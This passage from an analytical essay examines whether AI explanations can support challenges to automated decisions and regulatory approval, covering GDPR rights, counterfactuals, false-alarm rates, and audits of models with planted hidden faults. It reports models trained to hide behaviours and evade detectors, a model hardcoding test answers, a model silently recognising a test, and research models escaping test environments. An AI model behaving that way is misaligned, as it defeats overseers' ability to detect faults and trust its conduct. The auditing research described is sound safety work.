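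Agreement between models can also mislead. All 100 are trained on the same records, so they may all deduct points for district B because of the missing payment reminders. They would all refuse her, and the bound would be zero even though the refusal was a mistake.

Two of the three kinds of evidence therefore concern faults in one person's data, either a wrong entry or a missing relevant fact. An applicant whose file has either fault may gain more from seeing the file and adding to it than from any explanation of the model.

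### Does the law already give people this evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit more evidence. They think the right to an explanation could include trying other inputs in the model and learning how far equally good models disagree. They also cite recital 71 of the GDPR, an introductory passage under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors.

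Some of these claims have more support than others. The CJEU has confirmed the right to check personal data, and its suggestion about varying the data comes close to letting applicants try other inputs. The case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker, because the court asked for the procedure the company actually applied, and a lender that used one model could say it never applied the other 99.

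To meet all these requests, the lender would have to spend money on training extra models and answering letters, and perhaps reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They also say that the usual explanation methods alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. This goes further than the court's ruling, which left room for counterfactual information to satisfy the duty to explain. A lender could meet that duty without giving the applicant the evidence she needs to win a challenge.

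### When a counterfactual does help

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularized counterfactual explanations in 2017, arguing that these would help people contest decisions by identifying the facts that had mattered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, partly agree. They distinguish evidence strong enough to reverse a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review, and require only the second. A counterfactual can meet that standard even if it doesn't prove the decision was wrong.

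Discrimination is the clearest case. If an employer's model would have offered a candidate an interview had he been white, that alone may be enough to challenge the decision, whether or not the model was right about how well he would do the job. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, challenged rejections that involved personality tests. He had to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, and also that the result was connected to his condition and that the condition didn't affect his work.

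Counterfactuals can also help people see which missing fact to mention. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that rates a vegan at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. That pattern makes sense for people who get too little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much, so he can reasonably argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. He can argue this only because he knows enough about diet and his own illness.

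Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find wrong entries. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

The organisation can also choose which counterfactual to send. The lender could tell its applicant to pay off £2,500 of debt and leave out that she would have had 70 points at another address. Both statements are true, but after hearing only the first she would go away and save money, when the second might have led her to complain. Advice about what to change rarely mentions race, sex or age, because people can't act on them, yet those are often the facts that matter in a complaint.

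Checking for every kind of discrimination requires testing many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Even if each sensitive attribute has only one alternative value, there are 7 combinations to test with three attributes and 1,023 with ten.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is needed because someone with unlimited questions could copy the model or infer private information. They accept that this would be expensive, and that people who learn how a model works may change their applications to suit it, which would probably favour those who are already better off.

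### What the lender can supply now

With a points score or a moderately sized network, the lender can already meet most of these demands without a general solution to explainability. It can show the applicant her file, correct it, rerun her application and answer a few questions about other inputs.

A language model that reads whole applications and recommends decisions is harder to explain in the way the CJEU requires. Its written reasoning may leave out what changed its answer, as in the experiments with planted hints, so the lender can't copy that reasoning into a letter as the procedure actually applied. The lender can change one fact in the documents and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes. But there are far more possible changes to a document than to a form with three boxes, and a small change in wording might also alter the answer.

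The applicant from district B would have trouble even with a points score. Her file is correct, and she may have no further evidence to offer, because she doesn't know about the missing reminders. But if she asks what would have happened at another address, the answer gives a reviewer a reason to look at how the lender collected its records in her district.

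## What must be shown before policy can rely on explanations?

The lender can already give a refused applicant most of what the law requires. A regulator may want explanations to support larger conclusions, such as that a credit model contains no unfair shortcuts or that a new language model is safe to release, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

### What would prove an explanation wrong?

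| Policy use | Claim the explanation has to support | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying a decision to one person | Certain facts about her led to the refusal, and a stated change would have reversed it | An examiner makes the change, reruns the application, and the model still refuses |
| Auditing a deployed system | The model doesn't rely on a forbidden or faulty pattern for anyone it scores | An examiner finds people whose results change with the pattern |
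| Deciding whether a developer may release a frontier model or train it further | The model has no hidden tendency to cause serious harm, even in situations nobody has tested | The model causes such harm, or the same method clears a model in which examiners have planted such a tendency |

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The lender can test its claim about one applicant in seconds, even if its model is a neural network. The other two claims are that something is absent, which is harder to show. An explanation of 500 loan decisions can't prove that the model will ignore the applicant's district in the 501st. An examiner can at least switch the district on every application in the lender's files and see whether the decisions change, but nobody can list every situation in which a language model will be used.

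Testing a frontier model's behaviour may not be enough either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that behavioural tests are unreliable for detecting deception. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but can't be relied on. Explanations could therefore be most useful for detecting deception, which is also where they are hardest to verify.

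To support either claim of absence, a method must yield a precise claim, detect faults that examiners have planted, and have known rates of misses and false alarms. Its results must be stable, cover all the behaviour in question, and remain valid when developers train against the method. The method must also be cheap enough to repeat and open to outside examiners. These requirements go beyond Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for papers, which doesn't include error rates.

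### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, and 1% of them have a serious fault. Its test catches 90% of the faulty models and raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound ones. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty models, but also 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. As a formula,

P(fault | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

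The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 15% |
| The test catches every fault | 17% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 65% |
| 30% of models have a fault | 89% |
| A second, equally accurate and independent test must agree | 77% |

A regulator can trust alarms much more if the test raises fewer false ones, but only slightly more if it catches more faults. Requiring two tests to agree also helps, but the pair catches only 81 of the 100 faulty models. The tests also may not be independent, since two attribution methods that fill in missing inputs in the same way can make the same mistakes.

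A test can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. The regulator in the original example stops 5.5 sound models for every faulty one. That is worthwhile if releasing a faulty model causes more than 5.5 times as much harm as delaying a sound one, which could well be true of a model that can carry out cyberattacks. For credit models, the regulator would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to rerun real applications through the model. If the rerun reveals unfair refusals, the case against the lender no longer depends on the explanation method.

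A clean result is harder to confirm. In the example, 10 of the 9,415 models that pass are faulty, so passing lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%. But those figures depend on the 1% starting estimate, and developers release too few frontier models for anyone to estimate that rate by counting faulty ones. If one expert puts the chance of a fault at 1% before the test and another puts it at 20%, the same alarm should raise their estimates to 15% and 82%.

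### How many planted faults are enough?

Examiners can estimate how often a method misses faults by planting faults in models and having investigators use the method to look for them without being told what they are. A method that misses 5% of faults has a 0.95ⁿ chance of finding n in a row, which first falls below 5% at n = 59 (4.8%). If a method finds all 59 planted faults, examiners can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind.

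| Planted faults | Missed | Miss rate that examiners can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Below 35% |
| 14 | 0 | Below 20% |
| 59 | 0 | Below 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Below 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Below 1% |

The same numbers apply to false alarms. To claim a rate below 5%, examiners need to test the method on 59 sound models and get no alarms.

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and resemble the ones that matter. *AuditBench* has 56 models, close to 59, but they contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. If a method that finds a behaviour in one version always finds it in the other three, a perfect score amounts to 14 successes and supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 20%. *AuditBench* ran its investigating agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which shows how much the agent's success depends on luck but adds no new faults.

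Examiners also have to check that a planted fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a method for exposing hidden behaviour. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model did, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. The researchers set these rules in advance, and only seven of the models passed.

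If the other six models contained no fault, a perfect method would find faults in only 7 of the 13 and appear to miss nearly half. Screening avoids that mistake, but it also removes subtle faults, which may be the hardest to find. The new method worked on all seven remaining models, which, by the calculation above, supports a miss rate below 35% for faults that are already easy to trigger.

### How well do investigators find planted faults?

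No method tested in *AuditBench* comes close to a 5% miss rate. The investigating agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, which still left a miss rate of 42%. This tool used another model to write many varied pieces of text, had the model under investigation continue them outside its usual chat format, and showed the results to the agent.

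The scoring was also generous, because a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. Even after a successful run, a regulator would have about nine other guesses to investigate. The benchmark's main results include no false-alarm rate, and the same procedure would produce ten guesses about a sound model too. Some guesses scored as wrong may be correct, because the researchers didn't remove the original model's unwanted behaviors before planting new ones.

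One tool seems to have caused false leads directly. It compares a model's internal activity during honest and dishonest responses, then pushes that activity in the honest direction. Under this tool, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they helped more with one group of models, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

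In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The model tended to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Examiners therefore need to test a method together with the people or agents who will use it.

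These figures may underestimate what a well-funded audit can do, because the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and could write only 25,000 tokens before giving its guesses. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow extra training can leave clear traces inside a model. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Does an explanation find the right mechanism?

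An audit can succeed without explaining how a fault works. Before a regulator relies on an account of a model's internal workings, researchers have to test that account as well. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Its two parts use four narrow tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

In one part, a method has to find a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that a network uses for a task. For example, a network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers keep the proposed circuit and replace everything else with activity from a sentence that has a different answer. They then measure the margin m by which the network still prefers "Mary" to the other answer, and calculate

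faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m of the full network − m with nothing kept)

Suppose the full network's margin for "Mary" is 4, and the margin falls to −4 when the researchers replace everything. If the margin is 2 when they keep only the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full network's margin.

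Mueller and colleagues repeated this for circuits of many sizes and averaged the distance from 1. Random circuits were usually about 0.7 away. In the largest model, the circuits found by the best methods were 0.01 away on sentences like the one about Mary and 0.18 away on difficult school science questions.

A method with high faithfulness may still not have found the right circuit. The researchers also trained a network to use a circuit they had chosen, so they knew the correct answer. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44. The method with the best overall faithfulness scored only 0.71, behind a simpler method (0.78) that had been less faithful on almost every task. This is only one artificial network, but the result suggests that faithfulness alone is not enough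 to certify a mechanism.

In the benchmark's other part, a method has to locate a concept inside the network. For 17 + 25, the concept might be the 1 that people carry from the ones column. Researchers replace the activity that supposedly represents it with activity from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method predicted the changed answer correctly at most 65% of the time. When the concept was the answer to an easier science question, the best methods were right 99–100% of the time. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

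The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report later progress on both parts. Combining several methods, or leaving out components whose effects were unstable, produced better circuits. More flexible methods were substantially better at locating concepts.

So on a few small tasks, researchers have met the requirement for precise, refutable claims, but they have not met the requirement for coverage. When locating concepts, Mueller and colleagues removed all examples that the model answered wrongly, which are the ones a regulator would most want explained. The computation required is another obstacle. Measuring the effect of every connection exactly takes at least one run of the network per connection, which was impractical for the two largest models they tested. The faster methods estimate the effects.

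### When developers train against the test

Once approval depends on a test, developers have a reason to train models that pass it. They can do this without meaning to cheat. If a team tries 20 training recipes and keeps the one whose model triggers the fewest alarms on the test, it may have removed the fault the test is meant to detect, or it may have found a recipe that hides the fault.

*AuditBench* gives some idea of the effect. It trained models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised the model's earlier confessions. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents, tools that examine internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training. After the stronger training, they lowered it by an average of 3.5 points compared with chatting alone. Success averaged 22.2% across all tools on the hardest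 group of models, which had learned from examples and received the stronger training.

But the researchers trained the models to avoid confessing, not to evade the internal tools. A fuller test would have a separate team train a faulty model until the detector no longer flagged it, then check whether the fault remained. Without such a test, a regulator should be wary of accepting a clean result from a detector that the developer used during training.

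The meaning of stability is less clear. Two methods meant to measure the same thing in the same model should agree. But if the lender retrains its network, the new network may use different inputs, in which case a correct explanation should change. The regulator should therefore require a new audit after retraining, but should not require its result to match the old one. Under the lender's hypothetical budget, monthly retraining would require 1,200 hours of audits a year for an opaque model and 60 for a readable one.

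### Who gets to run the tests?

Outside examiners need more access to a model than a chat window provides. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* had the model continue raw text, which public chatbots normally don't allow. An examiner who could only chat with the model would have been closer to the 35.5% success rate than to the 58.0% rate. In Anthropic's earlier auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's internals and training data.

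*Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article by Holz in *Science*, describes how much outsiders currently depend on developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

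Access to the model isn't enough if the developer also chooses the test. An outside body should select the planted faults and keep them secret, much as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps a private test set. The test would also need to include models without faults, so that investigators can't succeed by reporting a fault in every model.

### Fund the research, or require the results?

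Amodei thinks it is too early to make companies examine their models' internals, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which ones behave more responsibly.

He also said that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "Most" is a low bar for approving models, since a method that missed 49% of faults would meet it. The best tool in AuditBench found most faults on average, but it worked by prompting the model rather than inspecting its internals, and its success rate was far lower on the hardest models.

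Amodei's more ambitious goal is an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. In 2025 he expected it between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He thinks this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and they used the full two years, they would have only until 2029, a year before his earliest date for the MRI. The plan also depends on companies slowing down when they have a lead.

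More recent statements from his own company don't suggest the problem is getting easier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was becoming really hard. He thought keeping up would require new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. The company's interpretability team has meanwhile turned to uses that could help within 18 months.

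Other proposals rely more on public funding. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends funding research through American agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. It also recommends that CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, develop a standard form for companies to disclose what they know about their models' internals. ARI doubts that anyone will fully explain frontier models, and would use interpretability as one kind of evidence among several.

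*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reaches a similar conclusion for another reason. It argues that people won't adopt systems they consider unpredictable, so the United States should speed up interpretability research to keep its technological lead.

It is riskier to offer tax credits or preference in government purchasing for "demonstrable" interpretability, as ARI suggests. Until someone defines what counts as demonstrating it, a developer could qualify with an attractive map of features that predicts nothing. A standard disclosure would be more useful if it stated how many planted faults a method had found and missed, how often it reported faults in sound models, and whether the developer had trained the model against the method.

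Governments can't simply borrow such standards from existing research. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed papers on recommendation systems that claim to be explainable. They found five kinds of evaluation:

- case studies
- comparisons with other systems
- trying different settings
- surveys
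- tests of the system in operation

The papers tested whether a system met its designers' specifications much more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. A lender's system could pass the first kind of test by listing three reasons in every letter, even if no applicant could use them. CSET advises governments to invest in standards and in people who can judge evaluations, but cautions that other areas of research may differ.

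A much larger review by MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests that the problem is widespread. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, it found only 126 (0.7%) that had validated their methods with people. That percentage makes the field look worse than it is, because many of the papers may have made no claim about human users. But even among the papers that claimed their methods were interpretable to humans, about half had not validated them with people.

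Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should help to produce scientific evidence as well as draw on it. They suggest that disagreement between experts can prompt governments to speed up that work. To test explanation methods, a government could pay for a shared collection of models that includes at least 59 independent faults and as many sound models. It would have to pay before anyone knew whether the methods would pass, but a failure would also be useful because it would stop regulators from relying on them too early.

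### Could policy do without explanations?

A regulator could instead rely on tests of behaviour, records of the data and liability for harm. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman argues that explanations can support trust only alongside testing, independent audits and updated liability rules. She cites a study of 20 organisations that used explanations mostly to help their own engineers rather than inform the people affected.

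One of her examples is the algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England partly by their schools' past results. The rule was simple, and students were outraged when they learned of it, which shows that understanding a system doesn't make people trust it. But students also learned from the explanation what to object to, so the case is a poor argument for doing without explanations.

*Behavioural tests* can show how often a model fails on cases like the tested ones. If an examiner checks 3,000 randomly chosen loan applications and finds no unfair decision, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The examiner needs to define "unfair" but doesn't need to know how the model works. By the same calculation, showing that a language model does something dangerous in fewer than one conversation in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a failure. Those conversations would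 also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's researchers found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so, which behavioural tests alone might not have revealed.

Data records can show where examples came from, whether the developer had permission to use them, and what data the developer left out. Checking a random sample of labels also gives an upper estimate of the error rate. If 59 randomly chosen labels are all correct, probably fewer than 5% of all the labels are wrong. But records can't show what the model learned. In the experiment on emergent misalignment, a regulator with a complete and accurate record of the insecure code could not have predicted from it that the model would become hostile.

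*Liability* gives developers and lenders a reason to find faults themselves, by whatever method works, and it can compensate people for harm that no test predicted, but it doesn't certify a model in advance. An applicant who has to prove that a fault in the model caused her loss may still need an explanation to win. A law could avoid this by holding the lender responsible for wrongful refusals whatever their cause, although someone would still have to show that a refusal was wrongful. For frontier models, the main difficulty is the scale of the possible harm, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and money may not repair the worst harms.
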